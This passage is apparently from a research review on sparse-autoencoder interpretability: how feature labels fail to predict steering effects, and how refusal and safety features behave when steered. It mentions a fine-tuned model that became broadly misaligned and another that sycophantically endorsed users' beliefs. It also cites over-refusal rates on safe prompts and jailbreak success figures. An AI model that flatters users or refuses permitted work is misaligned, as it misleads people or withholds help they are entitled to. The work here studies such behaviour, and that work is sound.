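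The "cookies" feature splits only partly. Levinson reports that the old feature's firing has a correlation of 0.741 with that of the food feature and 0.875 with that of one of the web features. If these two new features never fired on the same token, the squares of the correlations could add up to at most 1. They add up to 1.31, so the two features must still overlap a good deal. The web feature is also described as "weaker for food mentions", not absent. For the three "let" features, the squares add up to 0.90, which is compatible with a clean split.

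The improvement was small overall. On GPT-2 large, the average correlation between pairs of features fell by 7.5%. Levinson also had a judge model use each feature's description to tell real examples from altered ones, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning a perfect score. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of the matched features improved. The old "let" feature had scored 0.641, while the three new ones scored 0.646, 0.273 and 0.497, so two of the narrower labels predict less well than the broad one they replaced. Reconstruction error grew by 9.3%. When Levinson made the penalty stronger still, correlations between features rose. He thought this happened because the penalty was forcing apart directions that belong together.

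The SAEs for Gemma had not finished training, so Levinson treats those results as only a sign of the likely direction. He also measured when the new features fire but did not steer with them, so "let" as permission and "let" as a suggestion may still have much the same effect despite their different labels.

### Are the most active features the least clear?

An average over all features may hide a problem with the few that matter most. Zhang and Wang call a feature dominant if it accounts for a large share of the SAE's total activation. On an input x, the dominance of feature i is

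ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

In the first toy case of this report, two features had activations of 2.5 and 1.5, so their dominance was 0.625 and 0.375. A feature's mean dominance is its average dominance over many inputs. Zhang and Wang call a feature monosemantic if it activates on a single coherent concept. Since they couldn't list all the concepts in a real model, they tested how well a short explanation predicts the feature's activation.

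They evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven types, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. For each SAE, they ranked the features by mean dominance, divided them into quarters, and sampled 20 features from each quarter. A language model read the 20 texts that activated a feature most strongly and wrote an explanation of at most 15 words. Using only that explanation, the same model then ranked three new texts on which the feature's activation was high, medium and low. The score is the percentage of questions with all three texts in the right order. Guessing would give about 17%.

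Features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. This gap of 2.3 percentage points is statistically significant across all the SAEs, but it is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. In two of the seven types, Gated and JumpReLU, the dominant features scored slightly higher, but not significantly. BatchTopK SAEs had the largest gap, at 5.9 points.

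Zhang and Wang suspect that the two exceptions come from their settings, which left many features active at once. They also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts, so that they did not need a language model as judge. The dominant features were significantly less clear in 71 of the 105, including all 15 JumpReLU SAEs but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones. This supports their explanation more for JumpReLU than for Gated.

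A low score doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings. It may have one meaning that is hard to explain in 15 words, although the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations on 28 SAEs. They also say that dominant features contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only activation. In the two prompts that Templeton and colleagues examined, a feature's activation poorly predicted the effect of ablating it. The result is better read as a reason for caution about the features that a researcher is most likely to notice.

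Zhang and Wang also found the reverse of polysemanticity, which they call feature sharding, where features with different labels have nearly the same effect. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The features fired 316 and 57 times in total, but only 7 times on the same token. Their decoder directions were still similar, with a cosine of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activity, by the same amount, in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both directions raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the overall changes in output were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.94. Someone judging by the texts on which these features fire would expect two different interventions, but the two are almost the same.

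### One feature, many outputs

Even a feature with one meaning can have different effects in different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests how often this happens in Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each.

The study borrows two terms from programming. A "value-like" feature, which the title calls a concept, carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A "pointer-like" feature, which the title calls a function, supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed a phrase the last time it appeared. To find value-like features, the researchers searched for those that let them change the country the model associates with a city. To find pointer-like ones, they looked for features active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying random words, applying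 made-up rules and translating.

They then removed one feature at a time, in up to 64 contexts where it was active. For each context they compared two runs of the model:

1. In one run they replaced the model's activity with the SAE's full reconstruction.
2. In the other they used the same reconstruction without the feature.
3. They subtracted the logits of the first run from those of the second, which gave a list of changes covering every token in the vocabulary.

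Using the reconstruction in both runs ensures that the difference comes from the feature and not from the SAE's errors. Each context gives one vector of changes. If the feature always promotes the same words, all the vectors point the same way. The researchers measured how closely the vectors align by averaging the cosine between every pair.

A low average can have several causes. If half the vectors point one way and half the opposite way, the average is close to zero even though they all lie on one line. The researchers therefore checked separately for a line with two opposite ends, for several distinct directions, and for a cloud confined to a few dimensions. A cloud with none of these shapes might be diffuse or might fit no category.

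Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had one consistent direction. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14% and 36% had effects concentrated in a few dimensions. Of the 239 pointer-like features, 159 fitted no category, 74 were diffuse, 3 had one direction and 3 occupied a few dimensions.

Pointer-like features still affect the model's performance. When the researchers removed nine of them together in a task that required looking up a word in the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Inconsistent effects are to be expected, because a copying feature, like the "opposite" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, has to promote different words in different prompts.

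The study also found that a feature's whole effect on the output rarely reverses. Only 14 of the 10,632 value-like features, and none of the pointer-like ones, had effects that lay along one line and pointed in both directions. But a single behaviour can reverse even when the whole effect does not. If removing a feature changes hundreds of logits in a different pattern each time, the few that determine whether the model refuses may rise in one prompt and fall in another.

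These results come from one layer of one small model, and many features didn't fit any category. The researchers also chose pointer-like features because they were active almost everywhere, and didn't test whether each had a single meaning. The effects of these features could therefore vary partly because some of them have several meanings.

### The same "China" in different questions

Groups of features provide stronger evidence that one meaning can serve several uses. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also studied Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. Removing features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text left small connected groups, which they call components.

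The main components for China were identical whether the prompt asked for the capital or the currency. The components for "language" were almost the same for China and Nigeria. When the team switched off the China component and strengthened the Nigeria one, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja" and a question about China's language with "English", Nigeria's official language. The same intervention therefore promoted different words depending on the question, and the team could predict which. The intervention succeeded in 96% of cases, on prompts worded differently from those used to find the components.

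This worked less well for other kinds of knowledge. Swapping one word for another in translation tasks succeeded 75% of the time, and swapping one verb for another succeeded 48%. Attempts to change the operation on a verb, for example from giving its past tense to giving its opposite, failed completely for synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. For verbs, the best results also came from components found in that particular prompt, so there is less reason to think these components are the same across prompts.

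Deng and colleagues also saw signs that SAE features are still somewhat polysemantic. Some components for the word "beautiful" contained features described as about Scotland, and none of the components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain in their descriptions. Bad descriptions could also explain these results. A component can keep the same role in many prompts even if the labels of its features don't describe that role.

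### Telling the two apart

A researcher can separate the two explanations by independently changing what the feature responds to and the task in the prompt. Suppose the feature in the earlier "safety warnings" example also fires on legal disclaimers. The table uses invented numbers to show how strengthening the feature might change the risk of a harmful answer.

| Text that activates the feature | What the user wants | Change in risk if the two meanings have different effects | Change in risk if the request decides the effect |
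|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | First aid | −1 | −1 |
| Warning | To hurt someone | −1 | +1 |
| Disclaimer | First aid | +1 | −1 |
| Disclaimer | To hurt someone | +1 | +1 |

A researcher who compared only the top and bottom rows would see a reversal from −1 to +1 in both columns and could not tell which explanation was right. In the middle rows, a sign that follows the text would show that the feature is polysemantic in a way that matters for risk, while a sign that follows the request would show that the effect depends on context. In practice, both may happen at once.

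This test works only if the researcher has found both meanings, and a random sample of text may contain neither. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. On a small random sample, the explanation "Socrates" would look perfect because it would correctly predict that the feature never fires. The researcher needs to collect texts on which the feature fires, at every strength, and check whether they fall into unrelated groups.

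Grouping a feature's effects can't replace grouping the texts that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* points out that a feature whose effects fall into several distinct groups isn't necessarily polysemantic, since the groups may reflect different prompt templates or positions in the text.

Another test is to split the feature into narrower ones and repeat the intervention. A larger or jointly trained SAE might have one feature for warnings and another for disclaimers. If each one's effect on risk has the same sign in both requests, the original reversal came from mixing two meanings. If the warnings feature still lowers risk in one request and raises it in the other, polysemanticity was not the whole cause.

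If the feature has several meanings, a larger SAE could solve the problem because it has room for more directions, each with its own label and steering strength. It can't solve the problem if the feature has one meaning that later layers use in several ways, because a larger SAE changes only how researchers describe the model's activity, not what those layers do.

A large enough SAE might also divide features by context, with one for warnings in first-aid questions and another for warnings in requests to hurt someone. That would help researchers recognise the context, provided the model had already represented it at that token and layer, but it would not necessarily give them a safer intervention. If the two features had nearly the same decoder direction, like the features for "the" and for possessives, strengthening either one in the same prompt would have nearly the same effect. Using a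 larger SAE can also bring back some of the problems it was meant to solve, since *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider SAEs in its tests.

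## Does a label taken from a feature's strongest activations predict what it does?

A large SAE has too many features for people to study one by one, so language models write most of the labels, basing each feature's label on the texts that activate it most strongly. The standard method comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to single neurons. A second language model describes in a few words what the texts have in common, and researchers score the description by how well a model can use it to predict the feature's activation on other texts.

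This method leaves out a feature's weak activations, which can be far more common than its strong ones and, as with the "Arabic script" feature, less specific. It also doesn't test the feature's effects, because it doesn't involve changing the model's activity.

SAE training does little to ensure that a feature's strongest activations predict the effect of steering with it. Training links the feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, because the direction has to help reconstruct the model's activity wherever the feature is active. But training doesn't use the gradient of the behaviour, and the effect of adding a small amount of the direction depends on that gradient. Steering also adds the direction on tokens where the feature would have been inactive, and the labelled examples include none of those tokens. A description could therefore predict the feature's activations perfectly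 without predicting the effect of steering.

Researchers found this problem in neurons before most of the work on SAEs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that even high-confidence explanations had little causal efficacy, according to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's literature review.

### A "self-disclaimer" feature at five doses

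Researchers often check a label by steering the feature alone at one typical dose. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this covers only one cell of a larger grid, which varies both the dose and what the researcher steers. The researcher can steer a single feature, three features together, or a random direction that distorts the residual stream by the same amount.

They tested the idea on small chat models, which keep reusing a narrow vocabulary when asked open questions about themselves. They gave three models 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 procedural ones about things like recipes and car repair, and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each prompt. The recurring words included "consciousness" and "existence" for Qwen3-1.7B, words about being an AI and not a human for Gemma 2 2B, and words about science and what AI can do for Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they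 ranked SAE features by how much more strongly each activated on introspective answers containing the recurring words than on the other answers. They labelled the top features based on the answers that activated them most strongly, then steered the models with those features, mostly on a fixed set of three introspective and three procedural prompts.

One Qwen feature got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples often opened with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers steered with this feature on eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers per question at each dose. For scale, the residual stream vector had an average length of about 1,577 in the six fixed prompts. An answer counts as intact here if it repeats no five-word sequence and has a reasonably varied vocabulary.

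| Dose | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard detector flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Disclaimers became much rarer when the feature was strengthened at a dose of +500, whereas a feature that simply produced disclaimers should have kept them at least as common. The model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The label therefore failed to predict what strengthening the feature would do. The evidence that strengthening it has the opposite effect is weaker, because most of the answers at +500 had lapsed into repeating phrases, and disclaimers were already so common that an increase would have been hard to see.

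The standard detector missed this repetition because it looks for very short answers, one word repeated six times in a row, or long runs of one character. A researcher who relied on it could mistake a breakdown for a change of behaviour. For example, strengthening a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" to +1000 produced answers so broken that even this detector flagged 88.9% of them. The share of answers with philosophical words also fell from 48.6% to 1.4%, which on its own looks like a reversal of the feature's effect.

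Gemma provides a cleaner case. Its top feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" plus "human-comparison". At a dose of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of introspective answers, as the label suggests. But the model also called itself "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer. Since 61.1% of the answers contained both, a more cautious reading is that the label describes one effect of the feature but not another.

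Steering one feature at a time can also hide what several features do together. When the researchers suppressed three Qwen features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos" together, the model filled recipes with placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers. None of these labels suggests that the features help the model write a recipe. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the change, produced no placeholder text in 360 answers, although some of those sets broke the text in other ways. On Llama, part of the joint effect came from the larger total amount of suppression, since suppressing a single feature hard enough to match that total did about as much damage.

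Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't know how often labels fail in this way. They tested the 50 top-ranked Qwen features at five doses, producing 12,000 answers, and applied a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged a feature if, at some dose, the words typical of it became rarer while the text stayed coherent. It flagged one feature, whose steered answers turned out to be strings of words separated by commas. It also missed the "AI self-disclaimer" feature, because the words typical of that feature became more common. In addition, Qwen's text was already repetitive at the doses that changed its style. The result is therefore not evidence that the other labels were right.

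### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly track a pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. They give each feature an input score and an output score, and they measure effects by how changing one feature shifts the probabilities of the next token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that Arad and colleagues found few features that score high on both. If so, the features with the clearest labels will often be poor choices for steering, and a researcher who wants to change behaviour should select features by their output score.

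A label can also be based on a feature's effects on the output. The method that takes the least computation is the logit lens, which compares a feature's decoder direction with the vector that the model uses to score each token and lists the tokens that match best. It needs no steering but covers only the direct path to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) developed output-based descriptions in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. According to the same literature review, they showed that descriptions based on inputs don't capture causal effects. The review also describes a way to score labels by intervention, from Paulo and colleagues, who automated labelling for millions of features. This method picked out features that activation-based scores had missed.

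Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried labelling the Qwen feature from its effects. They showed separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, either the four answers that activated the feature most strongly or 12 answers steered with the feature at +500, without saying which kind they were. Both runs that saw the steered answers gave the label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The runs that saw the most strongly activating answers wrote about introspection and personal growth. None proposed "AI self-disclaimer", although half of those answers opened with a disclaimer.

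Some of the original mismatch therefore came from a poor choice of label. "Introspective self-reflection" fits the strongest examples just as well and would have been much closer to the contemplative voice. But only the steered answers showed that the style would also appear in answers about recipes and flat tyres. The new label, however, describes the output at a single dose, where much of the text was repetitive. The same procedure might have produced a different label at −1000.

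### Choosing features by their estimated effect

Researchers looking for the cause of a bad behaviour can't steer with millions of features one at a time, so they first pick a shortlist. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, compared two ways of doing this in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on other subjects too.

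OpenAI's earlier method compared this model with a well-behaved one and picked the 100 features whose activations differed most. The new method uses attribution. Let m be the log-probability of a particular answer, h the vector at one token of the prompt, and h̄ the average of such vectors over many prompts. The attribution of feature i at that token is

δᵢ = (dᵢ · g)(dᵢ · (h − h̄)), where g = ∇m(h)

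A feature's attribution estimates how much m would fall if the researcher reset the activity along dᵢ to its average. If that activity is 3 above average and the slope dᵢ · g is 0.5, the attribution is 1.5. A feature whose activity is 10 above average but whose slope is zero has an attribution of zero, although it would rank higher on a list of activations.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δᵢ over the tokens of the prompt for a bad answer and subtracted the same average for a good answer to the same prompt. Both answers share a prompt, so its activations are the same and the difference comes entirely from the slopes. They averaged this difference over 35 pairs and took the 100 features where it was largest. To check both shortlists, they suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, strengthened it in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The attribution shortlist contained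 more features that changed the behaviour in either direction, and the average change was larger. The same was true for 148 pairs of answers from a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

Choosing features by activation difference missed some causes because training can change a feature's activation without making it responsible for the behaviour. This method also requires two closely related models. Choosing by attribution misses features that could strongly steer the model but are no more active than usual in the chosen prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend ranking by the gradient alone to find those features. Attribution also assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as a feature moves towards its average value, so it works poorly when the behaviour is near saturation.

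The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases, and its label depended on which evidence the researchers used. GPT-5 described the web texts that activated it most strongly as long-form political argument about policy, governance and ideology. The logit lens showed that it promoted words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model wrote text that GPT-5 described as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Misaligned answers increased by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than with any other feature on either shortlist. A safety team that relied on the strongest activations might well have passed over it as a feature about politics, but the promoted words would have given them some warning.

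### Features that fire on "Thank you for sharing"

Comparing harmful and harmless answers can also pick out features whose strongest activating examples have little to do with harm. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) collected 7,916 harmful and 7,916 harmless answers to the same 3,958 prompts and recorded how often each SAE feature fired on each set. Morise then looked for directions that would make the firing pattern of Llama 3.1 8B more like that of the harmless set and less like that of the harmful one.

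Four of the ten most influential features fired on safety-related content or on the wording of refusal and compliance, such as "I cannot provide a" and "Sure, here's". The other six fired on phrases used to manage the conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Steering with all ten on 100 jailbreak prompts raised the average harmlessness score from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5. Another language model assigned the scores.

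Morise's method can select a feature that fires equally often on both sets, because it takes into account how the feature's decoder direction is predicted to change the activations of all the other features. In the toy SAE with three features, a dose along d₁ similarly changed the activation of feature 3. A feature for polite phrases could therefore rank highly if its direction raises features typical of harmless answers and lowers features typical of harmful ones. Someone choosing features by label would probably have discarded all six features as irrelevant.

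But it isn't clear that these features make the model safer. Morise read a few four-token fragments for each feature and did not report steering with them separately, so the four whose examples concern safety and refusal may account for most of the improvement. He also doesn't claim that any of the ten has a single meaning. The same doubt applies whenever researchers find "safe" features through contrast or steer with a "refusal" feature, because polite phrases and refusals often appear together.

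### The same word in two SAEs

The same label can accurately describe a feature in each of two SAEs, yet ablating one may matter much more than ablating the other. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using features for a single word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". These features are the easiest to compare because anyone can check whether two of them stand for the same word.

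Cho and colleagues subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active and measured the change in the logit of its word. They also checked whether the word kept its rank in the logit lens at the same layer, which would suggest that other features carried the same information. The word stayed within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time with LlamaScope SAEs, and 62–71% of the time with GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. They call the LlamaScope features locally redundant.

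The paper's abstract presents this as a contrast on the same base model, but the team tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the language models. Features described as "redundant" can still have an effect. On Llama, ablating them lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating comparison features in 31 of 32 layers, by an average of 1.83 in the layer with the largest drop. A word's logit can fall that much while its rank stays roughly the same.

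The comparison between GemmaScope and another SAE family, BatchTopK, is fairer because the team ran both on the same two Gemma models. On Gemma 2 2B, they found 474 cases in which both SAEs had a feature for the same word at the same layer. They ablated each feature, counted how many later layers this disturbed, and treated the two SAEs as agreeing if the counts differed by no more than two. The SAEs agreed in 93% of cases for words from code and mathematics, 48% for ordinary content words and 29% for function words. At layer 22, ablating the GemmaScope feature for "al" lowered the word's logit by 0.38, compared with 2.72 for the BatchTopK feature.

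The automatic labels don't show this difference. The GemmaScope feature was labelled "the word et", and the BatchTopK one "et al. citation abbreviation". Cho and colleagues had matched both features to "al" by their decoder directions. The GemmaScope feature may fire on "et" and promote the word that usually follows, which would make it a simple case of a feature whose input and output differ, but Cho and colleagues did not check this.

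An SAE's settings can change the size of the effect of ablating a feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the team compared SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active on each token. With 25 active features, ablating a single-word feature lowered its word's logit by 0.152 on average. With 100, the average drop was only 0.036, perhaps because more features shared the information. JumpReLU SAEs, which don't fix the number of active features, showed no trend. A null result from ablation may therefore depend on the SAE, and it doesn't prove that the label is wrong or that the model doesn't use the concept.

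### Where labels and effects agree

The single-word study also provides the broadest evidence that labels and effects can match. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, Cho and colleagues found that ablating single-word features lowered the logit of their own word in 178 of 208 layers, relative to ablating other features of similar activation. The token that activates a feature most strongly was also the one its decoder direction promotes most for 89% of single-word features, but only 12% of the rest. The labels on those other features could still be right, since a feature that fires on "New" could sensibly promote "York".

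Most of the effects were small. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, 38% of function-word features and 13% of content-noun features. On Gemma 2 2B, the drop was 13 to 30 times larger in late layers than in early ones, as expected if late features act on the output more directly. Some of the agreement also arises because the team only ablated features whose decoder direction resembled the model's own vector for the word. They tried to correct for this by comparing each feature with others whose directions were as similar to the word's vector as possible. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine comparisons, although close matches were scarce.

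Labels that describe a style of writing can also predict what a feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing Qwen's top feature, labelled "philosophy-of-mind", reduced the share of introspective answers with philosophical words from 93% to 9%. Strengthening another Qwen feature, labelled "humans creating art", to +500 raised the share of all answers with such words from 50% to 98.6%, although the words fit that label only loosely.

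The label matched the feature's effect most clearly in Llama, whose top feature was labelled "encyclopedic AI-capabilities". Strengthening this feature brought the matching vocabulary into 50–80% of answers about soup, engines and tyres, where it had been absent, and 83.3% of these answers were intact. Llama's SAE was also the only one of the three trained on the chat model itself. The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on earlier versions of the models, before chat training. This might explain Llama's clearer result, but Llama is also the largest of the three models, and the study didn't separate the two explanations.

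## Can strengthening a harmless or protective feature make a model less safe?

A label that describes vocabulary or style is fairly easy to check by looking for the relevant words in the output. A safety label is harder to check because a safe model has to refuse harmful requests and also answer harmless ones. A feature that makes every refusal more likely makes the model better at the first and worse at the second.

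Steering can also change a model's safety for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. Any large enough change to the residual stream can disrupt the model, whatever its direction, and the result may depend on which prompts the researcher chose. A random-direction control, like the one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, helps to distinguish the effect of the feature's meaning from general disruption. If adding a random direction of the same length, at the same layer and on the same prompts, changes safety just as much, the feature's label does not explain the change.

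### Strengthening a refusal feature

In an early test of a protective feature, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidate features to an activation of 12 and tested them on 250 other prompts. Feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently, so its label is based on its effect rather than on the texts that activate it.

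For the main tests, the team clamped this feature to 10 and to 12. WildGuard and XSTest are collections of safe and unsafe prompts. The safe prompts in XSTest sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The attacks build up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

| | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
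|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU answers correct | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K answers correct | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

As its label suggests, the feature made the model refuse many more unsafe prompts, but it did not make the model better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe WildGuard prompts was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the feature clamped to 10, and 28 with it clamped to 12. The results were better on Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals by 20 points on unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9 points on safe ones. Accuracy on MMLU still fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

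Phi-3 Mini's exam scores fell because it gave more wrong answers, not because it over-refused. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the exam questions, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. To test whether refusal was the cause, they strengthened a "philosophy" feature that had been active during the same Molotov refusal. The model began to discuss philosophy whatever the question, and it claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its accuracy could fall even further.

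This comparison suggests that clamping a feature so high damages the model's general ability, whatever the feature means. The rise in refusals depends more on which feature is clamped. Four other features also raised refusals when the team clamped them to 12, but the other candidates in the sample they show did not.

The team tested attacks on five topics. On the one they call "Pay", clamping the feature to 10 raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 27.5%, contrary to the feature's label, but clamping it to 12 lowered the rate to 17.4%. This is weak evidence that the feature's effect reverses, because the rise is small and a written instruction to consider safety also raised the rate on this topic, to 28.6%. Across all five topics, that instruction cut the average success rate to 29.4%, slightly lower than clamping the feature did, and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point. However,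 it also led the model to refuse 55.2% of the safe XSTest prompts.

### A chosen feature and a random one

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared a refusal feature directly with a random feature in two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. As in the earlier study, the researchers started from a single refusal, this time of a request for help with hacking. They tried the features active on at least five of its tokens and kept the one that worked best for steering. The table gives the share of prompts that Qwen3-4B refused.

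| Prompts | Unsteered | Chosen feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, from XSTest | 68.5% | 95.0% | 2.3% |
| Safe, from XSTest | 3.2% | 51.6% | 3.1% |
| Unsafe, from four other collections | 76.0% | 93.0% | 1.2% |
| Safe, from a set of everyday instructions | 0.8% | 28.5% | 4.3% |

The random feature made refusals collapse only on unsafe prompts, where the rate fell close to zero. He and colleagues write that refusals collapsed on safe prompts too, but those rates were already close to zero before steering, and the rate on everyday instructions rose slightly. The smaller model behaved similarly, refusing 26.3% of unsafe WildGuard prompts without steering, 40.1% with the chosen feature and 0.9% with the random one.

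A refusal rate near zero doesn't mean the model gave harmful answers. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Garbled or irrelevant text contains none of these phrases, so it counts as a non-refusal, as a harmful answer would. They also found that raising the dose of the chosen feature itself far enough brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero. They suspect that such doses disturb the model too much for it to reason properly.

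Strong disturbance seems to reduce refusals, at least by this measure. The increase in refusals with the chosen feature is therefore more convincing evidence that its direction matters, because disruption alone would have reduced them. The result also means that if a model stops refusing when a poetry feature is strengthened, the feature may have nothing to do with safety.

How protective the feature appeared also depended on the test prompts. When steered with the same chosen feature, Qwen3-4B refused 95.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts but only 54.9% of the unsafe WildGuard prompts, where it refused 40.5% without steering.

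### A safety feature in a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train another model. They trained their reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features and gave each feature a contrast score:

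sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the feature's total activation on the preferred answers, hᵢ⁻ is its total on the rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If the totals are 300 and 100 and C is 100, the score is 200/500 = 0.4. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating. The team treated features with positive scores as safe and those with negative scores as unsafe.

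Feature 3389 is one case where the effect matches the label. GPT-4o described the feature as being about refusing to engage in harmful activities and discouraging violence and hate speech. Shi and colleagues multiplied its activation by five while a reward model scored 20 pairs of answers about safety and 20 from ordinary chat. The preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. In one safety pair examined separately, the preferred answer's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected answer's score stayed the same.

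The team calls this test preliminary, and it covers only 40 pairs, with no random feature for comparison. The chat result is also less informative than it looks, because the feature is almost never active in chat and multiplying an activation of zero by five still gives zero. The test doesn't cover steering, which would add the feature's direction even where the feature is inactive. Even if a reward model scores cautious answers more highly, a chat model may not write them.

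The contrast score can cause a protective feature to be labelled unsafe. Shi and colleagues list feature 11702 among the unsafe features, as "harmful or unsafe content", yet GPT-4o and a human reader both described it as active on text about avoiding harm and showing respect. The label may come from example pairs like one in which a user asks for tips on a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred answer gives tips, while the rejected one refuses because the move is not a safe activity to encourage. If the data contain many such pairs, a feature for cautious language will be more active in the rejected answers and get a negative score. As with the harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, suppressing this feature as "unsafe" might weaken justified refusals as well as unnecessary ones.

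The team could still use the 32 features as a readout to find training pairs in which the preferred answer looked less safe than the rejected one. When they removed the 4% of pairs that scored worst on this measure and retrained the smaller reward model, its score on a safety benchmark rose from 92.3 to 94.2. Removing 4% at random raised it to only 93.0.

### Steering towards helpfulness or a format

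Developers also steer models for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this weakens refusals in three open chat models. They used steering vectors rather than SAE features. They computed these vectors, which are directions in the model's activity, by comparing its activity on two groups of texts.

The team built two vectors from harmless data:

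- **Compliance.** They wanted the model to refuse fewer harmless requests. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, and found a direction that separates the two.
- **JSON.** They wanted answers in JSON, a format that software can read. They averaged the change in the model's activity when they added an instruction to use JSON to a request.

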